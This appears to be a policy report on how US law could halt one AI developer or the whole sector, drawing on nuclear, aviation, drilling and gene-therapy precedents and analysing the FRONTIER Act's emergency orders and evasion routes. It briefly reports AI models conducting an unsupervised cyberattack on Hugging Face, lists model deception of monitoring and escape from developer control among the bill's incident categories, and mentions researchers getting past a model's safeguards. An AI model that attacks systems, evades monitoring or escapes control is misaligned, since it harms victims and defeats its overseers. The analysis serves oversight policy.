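On October 2, 2023, a collision involving a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had failed to disclose full details of the collision, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*. In its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the department said it acted because the cars were not safe for public operation, Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and the company's conduct put the public at unreasonable risk.

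The suspension covered both of Cruise's driverless permits, one for serving the public and one for testing. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver at the wheel. The department set no end date and gave the company a list of steps to complete before it could apply to have the permits reinstated.

Cruise's misleading statements were no reason to doubt its rivals' cars, so it made sense to let the rest of the industry keep operating. Waymo, the main rival, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to a California State Assembly paper. Cruise had still not regained either permit when General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

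On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on November 5, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo's cars can still use ordinary streets, and the company can still test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. The restriction will end when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

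Waymo had already tried to correct the problem once. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, it paused freeway rides in May 2026 and filed a recall report in June that described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. It resumed the rides later that year, but in November the DMV concluded that the earlier measures had not worked. OpenAI's second pause, in September, followed the same pattern. In both cases, a halt ended because a fix existed, without good enough evidence that the fix worked.

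The DMV's authority ends at the state line. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), Waymo chose to suspend driverless freeway trips everywhere else as well, which affected five of its 13 operating areas, three of them outside California. If its cars run much the same software in Phoenix as in Los Angeles, the company's pause matched the hazard better than the DMV's order did.

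### Stopping a shared design

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and almost shut off the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Four days later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, sent plant owners a bulletin titled *Nuclear Incident at Three Mile Island* (1979). It warned that parts of the incident had "apparent generic applicability" to other reactors by Unit 2's designer, Babcock & Wilcox, and might apply more widely.

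The commission had at least three groups of plants to choose from. That April, the Harvard Crimson reported that the commission's staff had called for considering further action at all light-water reactors, or all but one of the country's 72 licensed plants. A spokesman then said the staff had meant only the 43 pressurised-water reactors, nine of which Babcock & Wilcox had built. According to TIME's *Nixing Nukes*, some critics wanted every nuclear plant closed, while others pointed out that most plants had fairly good safety records and that demand for electricity would soar in the summer.

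The commission set the scope of shutdowns by reactor design. NRC's *Summary of Meeting Held on July 18, 1979* (1979) lists the eight other Babcock & Wilcox reactors and the six companies that held their licences. One of the reactors, Rancho Seco in California, shut down while its owner made short-term changes, and an NRC order of June 27 allowed it to restart.

The commission also applied a narrower halt and a wider one. Unit 1 at Three Mile Island was undamaged and closed for refuelling at the time, but the commission did not permit it to restart until 1985. The commission also stopped issuing new operating licences across the industry. According to the NRC's own history, this pause ended in February 1980 for fuel loading and low-power testing, and the first full-power licence followed in August. The accident thus led to a halt of six years at one site, weeks or months for one design, and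 up to 17 months for new plants of every design.

This combination still looks fairly sound. The NRC later acknowledged that similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had gathered the information and passed it on. Poor operator training and confusing control rooms were problems across the industry, and the commission dealt with them through new rules while most plants kept running. Halting a whole industry isn't always necessary when its companies share a problem, because they can sometimes fix it while still operating.

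The commission had ordered another group shutdown only 15 days before the accident. The Associated Press' *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (1979) reported that it closed five large reactors at once. All five had relied on the same engineering firm's faulty computer program to calculate how their pipes would withstand an earthquake. Of these cases, this is the closest to an AI halt triggered by a test result, because the regulator acted on a flaw in a shared tool before any pipe had failed.

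The regulator may have gone too far in this case. Jack Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, estimates that the shutdown cost at least $350 million and argues that the owners could have strengthened the pipe supports during the next planned outage. The commission's chairman said that no one had tried to calculate the cost, because the commission's job was safety. If a meltdown would do $100 billion of harm, the shutdown had to reduce the chance of one by at least 0.35 percentage points to be worth $350 million. A few months' protection against a very rare earthquake seems unlikely to have reduced it that much, although nobody could be sure how weak the pipes were until engineers had redone the calculations.

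Regulators first did too little about the Boeing 737 MAX. One flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed in October 2018, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had airlines tell their pilots how to respond to this fault, but let the aircraft keep flying. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, and the FAA did so two days later. The FAA lifted its order in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software.

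Grounding only Lion Air's planes would have missed the cause, since the next crash happened at a different airline on another continent. Grounding all Boeing aircraft would have stopped thousands of older 737s that did not have MCAS. The right scope was the 737 MAX, but the FAA grounded it only after a second crash had killed 157 people. Regulators often wait for a second failure because it is good evidence that the first wasn't a fluke, but waiting is too dangerous when the first failure might be a global catastrophe.

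### Stopping a shared method

In 2002 doctors in Paris found that a boy they had treated for a severe inherited immune deficiency had developed leukaemia. They had used a modified retrovirus, a virus that inserts its genes into a cell's DNA, to carry a working gene into his blood stem cells. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped a few very similar American trials. After a second boy in the French trial fell ill, the FDA widened the halt on January 14, 2003, to all 27 US trials that used retroviruses to put genes into blood stem cells, including trials for other diseases.

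The FDA knew of no such leukaemia among American patients, but it acted because the method itself explained the French cases. The virus had inserted itself near a gene that can drive cancer, and any team using the same kind of virus on the same kind of cell ran a similar risk. Trials that delivered genes in other ways continued. In April the FDA began to let some of the suspended trials resume, giving priority to patients with life-threatening diseases and no good alternative.

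Later events supported this choice. A child in a separate London trial that used a similar method also developed leukaemia, and so did more of the boys in Paris. The FDA had no jurisdiction over the French hospital, so its halt did not bind the one institution where the danger had appeared. The halt still protected American patients from the method, because the Paris trial could not harm them. Someone who misuses an AI model can harm people in any country, so a government that halts only its own developers protects its citizens less than the FDA protected American patients.

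### Stopping a whole field

The US government paused gain-of-function research after a series of accidents in federal laboratories in the summer of 2014, though none of them came from a gain-of-function experiment. These experiments give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, so that scientists can study how it might evolve. In the 2014 accidents, staff may have been exposed to live anthrax, a flu sample turned out to contain a much deadlier strain, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. The accidents showed that even good laboratories make mistakes, and a mistake with an enhanced virus could start a pandemic.

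In October 2014 the White House suspended new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It asked researchers who already had public or private funding to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects at the National Institutes of Health, and the agency later let ten of them continue. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, once it had a process for reviewing such proposals individually.

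Nearly half of the affected projects won exemptions, which suggests that the pause's first definition was too broad. Some of the exempted projects involved practical work on MERS, such as finding animals in which to test treatments. The pause was also too narrow, because it could not compel a laboratory that didn't need federal money. AI developers mostly pay for their own research, so withholding government funding alone would hardly slow them down.

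### How a court blocked the drilling moratorium

On April 20, 2010, Deepwater Horizon, a floating rig drilling a well for the oil company BP, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil was still pouring from the sea floor two months later. On May 28, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. The order stopped work on 33 wells that already had permits, and it barred new ones. At least 19 companies besides BP were operating deepwater rigs at the time.

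Salazar relied on his department's thirty-day safety review, which found that drilling becomes much more complex in deep water and recommended new equipment and procedures. He concluded that new deepwater wells posed an unacceptable threat to life and the environment until companies had installed that equipment. The government also worried that it could not handle a second blowout while the first was using up its resources.

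Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply vessels, sued along with other companies, mainly shipyards and service companies, that would lose business if the rigs stopped. On June 22, 2010, Martin Feldman, a federal district judge in Louisiana, blocked the moratorium in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al*. Under US law, a court can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The agency has to show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made, and Feldman thought the plaintiffs would probably prove that Salazar had not done so.

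Feldman objected mainly that the review contained evidence about one rig, but the order stopped all of them. He asked whether all airplanes were a danger because one was. The department had not analysed the dangers of the other 33 wells, and most of the rigs had passed an inspection after the explosion.

The cutoff was also hard to defend. The review discussed the risks of drilling in more than 1,000 feet of water and did not mention 500 feet, yet the order applied to drilling in more than 500 feet. The department explained that rigs have to float at depths over 500 feet, and that floating rigs lack some of the safety advantages of those that stand on the seabed.

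The review's summary implied that seven engineers had endorsed its recommendations. Five of the National Academy of Engineering's experts and three others publicly objected that they had never agreed to a blanket moratorium. The draft they saw had proposed a six-month halt only on exploratory wells in more than 1,000 feet of water.

Feldman found no sign that Salazar had considered a narrower order, such as suspending each rig until it complied with the new safety rules, although the department's regulations allowed it to suspend individual operations. The department also had not explained why the work would take six months.

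Feldman was less convincing when he dismissed the evidence of a shared fault. A blowout preventer is the last defence against an uncontrolled well. Its blades, called shear rams, cut through the drill pipe to seal the well. In one study that the government submitted, the rams on three of six rigs failed to cut their samples at a set pressure. In a follow-up, 7.5% of 214 samples did not shear below that pressure. Feldman found it incomprehensible that such results could show a problem at 500 feet, and they do not justify that depth. But if a safety device fails on half of the rigs tested, the problem is not confined to BP. Even the clean inspections were weak evidence of safety, because the inspecting agency was suspected of corruption and incompetence. Feldman conceded that compliance with the existing rules might be irrelevant if the rules or the inspectors were inadequate.

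Environmental lawyers objected to the ruling. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge’s Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* argued that the judge had ignored both the emergency and Congress's explicit intent that offshore drilling stop when necessary to protect the environment. David Guest, a lawyer at Earthjustice, said in the group's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* that if a 747 crashed because something failed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew why.

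Guest's comparison fits aviation practice better than Feldman's, because regulators don't ground all airplanes after a crash but do sometimes ground every aircraft of one model. But it supports Salazar's case only if the floating rigs shared whatever had failed on Deepwater Horizon, and in June 2010 nobody fully knew what that was.

An appeals court refused to reinstate the moratorium, and on July 12 Salazar issued a second one. He replaced the depth limit with an equipment criterion, halting wells whose blowout preventers sat on the seabed or on a floating rig. This stopped mostly the same wells as before, but the scope was now based on the suspected cause, and he supported it with a fuller record. He lifted the moratorium on October 12, seven weeks before it would have expired. Companies then had to meet new safety rules to get permits, and the first permit to resume a deepwater well of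 this kind came only at the end of February 2011.

Feldman was not persuaded that much had changed. He held the department in contempt for imposing the second moratorium after he had blocked the first, according to ELR, an environmental law journal. A divided appeals court reversed the contempt finding in 2012. The injunction had named the May 28 order and the notice that put it into effect, but did not forbid the department to issue a new order (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2010).

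In January 2011 the presidential commission on the spill concluded that the causes were systemic, since BP's contractors worked for much of the industry and government oversight was weak everywhere. The wide halt was therefore easier to justify than Salazar's first order suggested, but he lost because he could not show this in June 2010. An official who halts every AI developer above some amount of computing power could face the same objection, and would need to explain why the threshold is set where it is and why halting only the models that share the defect would not be enough.

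### Where the comparison with AI fails

The regulators in these cases usually knew who shared the suspected cause. The NRC could list every Babcock & Wilcox reactor, and the FAA knew which airlines flew the 737 MAX. No comparable register shows which AI developers used the same flawed training environment, or which models learned from another model's outputs. Companies keep their training methods secret, so a regulator might know that a defect is probably shared without knowing which developers to halt.

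Frontier AI also has far fewer companies than most of these industries. When the FDA halted 27 gene-therapy trials, many others continued. If four of the five leading AI developers train their models in the same way, halting that method would halt almost the whole sector and cost nearly as much. But having so few developers makes it easier to examine each one separately, the alternative Feldman accused Salazar of overlooking.

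A halt on physical activity is easy to observe. Anyone can see whether a 737 MAX is flying or a Waymo car is on the freeway, and an idle reactor sends no power to the grid. California could safely leave Cruise its permit for testing with a human driver, because an inspector could see through the window whether someone was at the wheel. Checking that a halted AI developer does only safety research is harder, because internal use of a model looks much like any other work in a data centre.

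The main difference from AI is that nobody could copy a reactor or an airliner while regulators studied it. The FAA took 20 months to clear the 737 MAX, and in that time no competitor built the same aircraft with the same fault. AI developers usually match or copy a rival's model within months, so a 20-month halt, let alone one as long as the three-year gain-of-function pause, would probably outlast any one developer's lead.

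These differences make halting by shared cause harder in AI, but they also show what a regulator would need. Each of the US agencies in these cases already had a statute, a permit system or a budget it could use, whereas the main US federal proposals for halting AI are still bills and drafts. The agencies also had records from before the accident. The NRC could warn the owners of similar reactors within four days because it already knew who had designed each one. To act as quickly, an AI regulator would have to collect confidential records of training methods, suppliers and model ancestry before anything went wrong.

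## What legal powers could halt one developer, and how could an order be evaded?

Congress has not passed a law that lets an official halt an AI developer on the grounds that its model is dangerous. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had to use its powers over exports. The most detailed proposal for a dedicated power is section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to stop work on a named model.

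Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, with two more members from each party (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released seven weeks earlier (*Congress moves at tech pace*). After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

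By early December, Trahan had put forward a revised version. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though the two are still talking, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The revision would still let the government block dangerous models and still sets no binding federal safety standards, but it would leave stronger state laws in place. The July text would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. That clause was aimed at laws such as California's SB-53, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. The deadlines, definitions and penalties below are those of the July text, and Congress could change any of them.

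### How an emergency order would work

The power covers any organisation that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of such a model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could be limited to certain users or purposes, or apply only while a particular safeguard is missing. With this power, the Commerce Department could have closed Fable 5 to the public in June while letting vetted defenders continue to use it.

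Each order has to name the developer and the models, describe what makes them dangerous, and state the conditions for lifting it. If the developer could correct the problem, the order must also describe the correction. The process has five steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice first, with a chance to respond or fix the problem. The Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close, but must explain why in writing.
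2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and reach a decision. The government must share the information behind the order, and it bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
4. To continue the halt, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses, with a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.
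5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal.

Under this timetable, if the developer asks for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, only five days remain to issue the final order. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order against the same work unless the facts have materially changed, so missing the deadline could end the halt.

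The provisional order and the first final order can together last 135 days, or about four and a half months. That is ample time to repair a safeguard, which Anthropic did in less than three weeks. But by the lower estimate, open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking by about the same four and a half months, so anyone may be able to download a comparable model by the time the Secretary has to consider a renewal.

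The developer's protections are weaker at the start than later. The Secretary both issues the provisional order and decides the hearing, and courts can review that order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaces it. A court can set aside a final order if it is arbitrary or capricious, the standard Judge Feldman applied to the drilling moratorium in 2010. He blocked that moratorium after 25 days, which section 8 would have made impossible. His main objection was that the government had evidence about one rig but stopped all of them. That objection would apply less to an order of this kind, because the Secretary has to make a finding about the named developer's own model.

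The same design makes section 8 awkward to use when several developers share a defect. If four companies had trained their models by the same flawed method, the Secretary would need four orders, each with its own finding and possibly its own hearing. The Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions, but need not publish provisional ones, so another company with the same flaw might not hear about it for six weeks.

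A developer that disobeys an order could be fined up to $10 million for each violation, and each day counts as a new violation. The bill's top tier covers developers that spend at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, or about $9 million a day. For a developer at that threshold, the maximum fine for one continuing violation would roughly double its development costs. A company that spends ten times as much might pay the fine to keep its lead. Anyone who wilfully violates an order could also go to prison for up to ten years, which is harder to treat as a business expense.

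### Which dangers would justify an order?

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, a frontier model must do at least one of the following:

- help someone to develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
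- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending".

Misuse and loss of control both fit this definition, but the threshold for harm is high. No human ordered or was watching the cyberattack on Hugging Face, yet it did far less than $1 billion of damage. To halt OpenAI's tests, the Secretary would have had to show a material risk that a similar attack could do that much damage. OpenAI could have disputed this judgement about what the models might do next at the hearing.

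Help with a weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available". Another clause excludes information that people can find in similar form elsewhere, unless the other source is itself a general-purpose AI model. This suggests that a developer can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's. But the weapons clause has no such limit, so a developer could argue that help from a freely downloadable model is publicly available. If an open-weight model caught up after four months, the halted developer could make this argument when its order came up for renewal. Ending the halt then may be right for hacking, but it would be more worrying for biological weapons, because each additional model that gives such help might reach people who couldn't have run the first one.

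The definition does not mention AI-accelerated research. A model that makes its developer's researchers twice as fast causes no incident by doing so, and any catastrophe would probably come from one of its successors. The wording requires that work on "a frontier model" contribute to an incident involving "a frontier model", and these need not be the same model, so the Secretary could argue that using today's model for research will contribute to the escape of tomorrow's. But if the successor doesn't yet exist, it would be difficult to show that its escape is impending. Section 8 would give the government power over internal use, which is where the research loop runs, but probably no legal ground for stopping the loop until late in the process.

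### What other powers could stop one developer?

| Power | Status in December 2026 | Who gives the order | What the order can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Bill | Secretary of Commerce | Development, deployment and internal use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Department of Homeland Security | The running of a model, wholly or partly |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Secretary of Commerce | Dangerous models in an emergency |
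| US export controls | In force | Department of Commerce | Access by foreign nationals |
| EU AI Act | In force | European Commission | A model's availability in the EU |

The June restriction on Anthropic was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. It was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). US rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

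This power suits a government in a hurry because the department can send a letter without a public finding or a hearing, and Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the court review that other agencies face. But it fits the hazard badly, because it gave the department no control over what Anthropic's American staff did with the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, but a developer that could would have been free to keep selling to Americans, including American hackers.

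Since then the administration has adopted a broader framework for clearing new models but has not published it, as Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. Section 8 would bar all federal officials, including the President, from using another power to limit a developer's work on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and the developer could sue to stop anyone who tried. The Commerce Department could still claim that an export order rested on a different ground, such as keeping valuable technology from foreign rivals. A court would then have to decide whether that was the real reason.

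The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, came out on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, shortly after the Hugging Face attack became public. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as authority to shut down or restrict risky models. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could give such orders in certain emergencies, including a loss of control, and could fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying one. A company could also have to pay up to $2 million a day for lacking the means to shut its model down. Requiring those means fills a gap in section 8, which assumes that a developer can stop its model when told to.

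The two bills could conflict if both became law. Under section 8, no other law authorises a halt for imminent catastrophic risk unless it refers expressly to section 8. If the Kill Switch Act contained no such reference, a developer whose model was out of control could argue that Homeland Security's order was unenforceable.

The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, promised "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" in an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They released a discussion draft on December 2 (Targeted News Service). Hashim and colleagues report that the Secretary of Commerce would get the emergency power almost at once, but most other measures, including placing government evaluators inside AI companies, would take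 18 months to start. During those 18 months, the Secretary could halt a developer but might lack the test results to justify it.

The FRONTIER Act has a similar delay. Officials would have 180 days to write rules for licensing independent evaluators, and the largest developers would have up to a year after the first licence to hire one. The emergency power has no such waiting period.

Anthropic's proposal, in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is narrower than section 8 because it would let the government act only against a model's release.

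The EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission power over individual companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The law calls these measures requests, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, equal to 60 days of the maximum fine for a single violation under section 8. The Commission may first negotiate with the provider and make any promises it offers legally binding.

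The Commission's power covers only the European market. The AI Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on sale. A recall could therefore stop Europeans from using a dangerous model while the developer continued to train it and use it in-house, whether in California or Paris.

### How could a halted developer get around an order?

The simplest way to evade an order is to rename the model. Section 8 addresses this by extending an order to any model made by modifying the named model's weights, whether by further training, compression or merging with another model. It also covers derived models, meaning those developed after the order and trained "in substantial part" on the named model's outputs, weights or internal representations. A developer therefore couldn't use the halted model to train a replacement and sell that instead.

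A developer could train a new model from scratch with the same methods. This model might well have the same dangerous capability, but it would be neither a modified nor a derived model. The Secretary could add it to the order if somebody noticed it. The developer could also use what the halted model had already produced. If that model had written better training software or found a more efficient design before the order arrived, its successor could benefit from the work without being trained on the halted model's output. This is a serious gap for AI-accelerated research, because this kind of research help is how one model speeds up the development of the next.

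A developer could also try to evade an order by moving the work to another company. However, the order binds the developer's affiliates, its successors, anyone who acquires its assets, and anyone who knows about the order and joins the developer in the halted work. A cloud company that knowingly hosted the model under another name would be breaking the law, as would a partner that took over the training run.

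The definition of an affiliate seems to contain a drafting error. Because it requires control "through an intermediary", read literally it covers a subsidiary that the developer owns through a holding company but not one it owns directly. The government could usually hold a directly owned subsidiary liable for acting together with its parent, but it would first have to prove that the subsidiary knew about the order and took part. Congress could fix this by adding the words "directly or indirectly".

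Staff are harder to restrain. Researchers who leave a halted company for a rival take their knowledge with them, and section 8 does not stop them from using it. They would violate the order only if they were still working with their old employer on the halted project. Much stricter limits would be undesirable, because a law that kept researchers from changing jobs would also keep safety researchers from leaving a careless company.

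Whether an order binds a new holder of the weights depends on how that holder obtained them. It would bind a buyer but not a thief, though other laws prohibit the theft. If the developer had published the weights before the order, people who had downloaded them could generally keep using them, because they are not acting together with the developer.

The hardest evasion to detect would be for a developer to withdraw its model from customers, announce that it had complied, and let a few teams keep using the model for research, without transferring anything. Section 8 doesn't provide for inspections, so the government would have to rely on another part of the bill, which requires the largest developers to give a licensed evaluator access to their records, staff and systems, and lets officials demand an extra assessment at any time. An evaluator could compare the developer's computing logs with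 the work it claimed to be doing, and check whether the halted model's weights had been loaded. The threat of prison would also help, because every engineer who knew about the secret use would have to stay silent.

Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire such an evaluator. A company with $4 billion in revenue could build an equally dangerous model, and the government would need another way to check that the company had stopped.

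### Does an order reach a rival that copied the model?

The derived-model clause seems to cover a model that an unconnected company has been training on the outputs of one the Secretary has just halted. The clause extends the order to "any model" trained in substantial part on the halted model's outputs and doesn't specify who must have trained it.

The rest of section 8 suggests otherwise. A separate clause lists the people an order binds, and an unconnected rival isn't among them. It is not an affiliate or a successor, and collecting another company's outputs without permission is hardly acting together with that company. Civil penalties apply only to people on that list. The rival also has no right to a hearing, because section 8 gives one only to the developer that receives the order. A court would be reluctant to punish a company under an order it had no chance to contest.

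The more plausible reading is that the clause stops only the halted developer and its associates from building derived models. Even on the broader reading, it would miss any model the rival had finished before the order. The government would also have to prove where the training data came from and that it made up a substantial part, a term the bill doesn't define.

The White House official Michael Kratsios has said that Moonshot AI distilled Fable to build the Chinese model Kimi K3. Even if he is right, an order against Anthropic under section 8 would not have bound Moonshot AI. The Secretary could issue a separate order against a rival, with a finding about the rival's own model. This might take only days if the rival were another US company. If the rival had no staff or assets in the United States, an order could do little more than deter American businesses from working with it.

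Congress could extend the derived-model clause to anyone who receives notice of the order, and give them the same right to a hearing. This would close the gap within the United States, but it would burden companies that had lawfully trained on a model's outputs before anyone knew the model was dangerous. Requiring developers to record which models' outputs they train on would be a less burdensome first step, since officials could see whose models to test.

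### Why would a developer test less?

A halt order can only come after someone discovers a danger, and the developer is usually best placed to discover it. Halting whichever developer finds a danger therefore gives developers a reason not to look. Some invented numbers show how strong that reason can be.

A developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. A thorough test costs $10 million and always detects the capability if it is there. If the test finds it, the government halts this developer alone, and the company loses $1 billion as customers leave for its rivals. If the model is dangerous and nobody finds out, there is a 5% chance of a disaster, which would cost the company $3 billion and everyone else $100 billion.

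Testing costs the company $10 million plus a 20% chance of losing $1 billion, or $210 million on average. Not testing exposes it to a 1% chance of losing $3 billion, or $30 million on average. The company therefore saves $180 million on average by not testing, while everyone else bears an expected loss of $1 billion.

Two changes could help. The government could be more lenient with a developer that reports a danger itself, for instance by imposing a shorter or narrower halt that cuts the developer's loss to $500 million. It could also have an independent evaluator test every model, which might catch, say, 90% of the dangerous models that developers hadn't tested themselves.

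| Rule | Average cost to the company if it tests | Average cost if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the developer that finds a danger | $210 million | $30 million |
| Halve the loss for developers that report | $110 million | $30 million |
| Have an evaluator test every model | $210 million | $183 million |
| Do both | $110 million | $183 million |

The company gains from running its own test only if leniency is combined with the evaluator. Leniency alone fails because a company that doesn't test is still unlikely to face consequences. With the evaluator alone, the company still saves slightly by not testing, but this matters much less because the evaluator finds most of the dangerous models anyway. If the government can have only one of the two, it should choose the evaluator.

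Widening the halt is a poor substitute for either. If a discovery stopped every developer with a comparable model, the company that made the discovery would lose fewer customers to rivals. But even if this halved its loss, the company would be better off not testing, as in the second row. Each discovery would also cost the whole industry money, so rivals would share an interest in no one testing too thoroughly.

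Companies also test because their staff care about safety, their customers ask for evidence, and they need to know what their products can do. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found, although no law required it to. The example shows only that a badly designed halt would work against these motives.

### How could the government learn of a danger anyway?

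The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. Such incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. In OpenAI's case, the 72 hours would have started by July 20, when the company connected the Hugging Face intrusion to its own models. They might have started on June 27, when a monitoring tool first raised an alert, but the bill doesn't define loss of control, and OpenAI's staff didn't think at the time that they needed to stop the run.

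This duty has a large gap, because a worrying test result does not count as an incident. If a developer's own test showed that its model could help to design a pathogen, the developer would not have to report this within 72 hours. The government might learn of the result only from a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use, or from the report that the developer publishes when it releases the model. The penalty for not reporting an incident is also small compared with the cost of a halt. The penalty is up to $1 million a day, so concealing an incident for 135 days would cost at most $135 million, while the company in the example would lose $1 billion by being honest.

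The independent evaluators partly fill the gap. If an evaluator determines that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and that the developer's safeguards are inadequate, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours for a possible emergency order. This duty covers test results as well as incidents. The evaluator also has a reason to report problems, since it can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The bill protects it from most lawsuits.

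The developer chooses its evaluator, however, and may prefer a lenient one. The bill requires conflict-of-interest rules, but an evaluator with only a handful of possible clients could lose much of its business by offending one. The 72 hours also begin only when the evaluator reaches its determination, so a hesitant evaluator could keep investigating for weeks. A regulator could instead assign evaluators to developers and start the 72 hours at the first credible sign of danger. The SAFE AI Act would rely on government evaluators, which avoids the commercial pressure, but the government would have to recruit people whom AI companies also want to hire.

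Some outside auditing may begin without a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

Outsiders can find dangers too. According to Roll Call, the report that prompted the June order came from Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The bill would let members of the public report incidents confidentially, but it would only require officials to review reports from developers. Requiring them to also review credible reports from employees and outside researchers would make them more likely to learn of dangers a developer doesn't report.

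The Secretary needs no new power to be lenient with developers that report dangers. The Secretary normally has to give a developer the chance to fix a problem before issuing a provisional order, so a company that reports a danger and already has a remedy might avoid a halt. One that conceals the danger until it becomes urgent could lose that chance. The Secretary could strengthen this incentive by publishing a policy that promises narrower orders to developers that report early.

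The government could also scrutinize the rivals of a developer that reports a danger. Under the bill, when officials need to monitor significant changes in risk, they can require an extra assessment from any of the largest developers. After one company reported a dangerous capability, officials could have every other large developer's evaluator run the same test within weeks. Rivals with the same capability would then face orders of their own, and the company that reported it would lose fewer customers to them.

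## What legal powers could halt the whole sector?

No federal law lets an official halt frontier AI development across the United States, and most of the bills before Congress deal with one developer or one model at a time. Extending them to the whole sector would take more than adding names to an order, because the government must meet different requirements to make a rule for all companies than to stop a particular one.

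### Orders against one company and rules for all

The distinction comes from two tax disputes in Colorado. Denver paved a street and divided the cost among the people who owned land beside it. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the US Supreme Court held that those owners had a right to a hearing to argue and present evidence. But when Colorado raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40%, the Court held in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915) that the owners had no such right. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that when a rule applies to more than a few people, they can't all have a direct voice in it and must rely on their power over the politicians who make the rules. In *Londoner*, the city had charged a small number of people, each on individual grounds.

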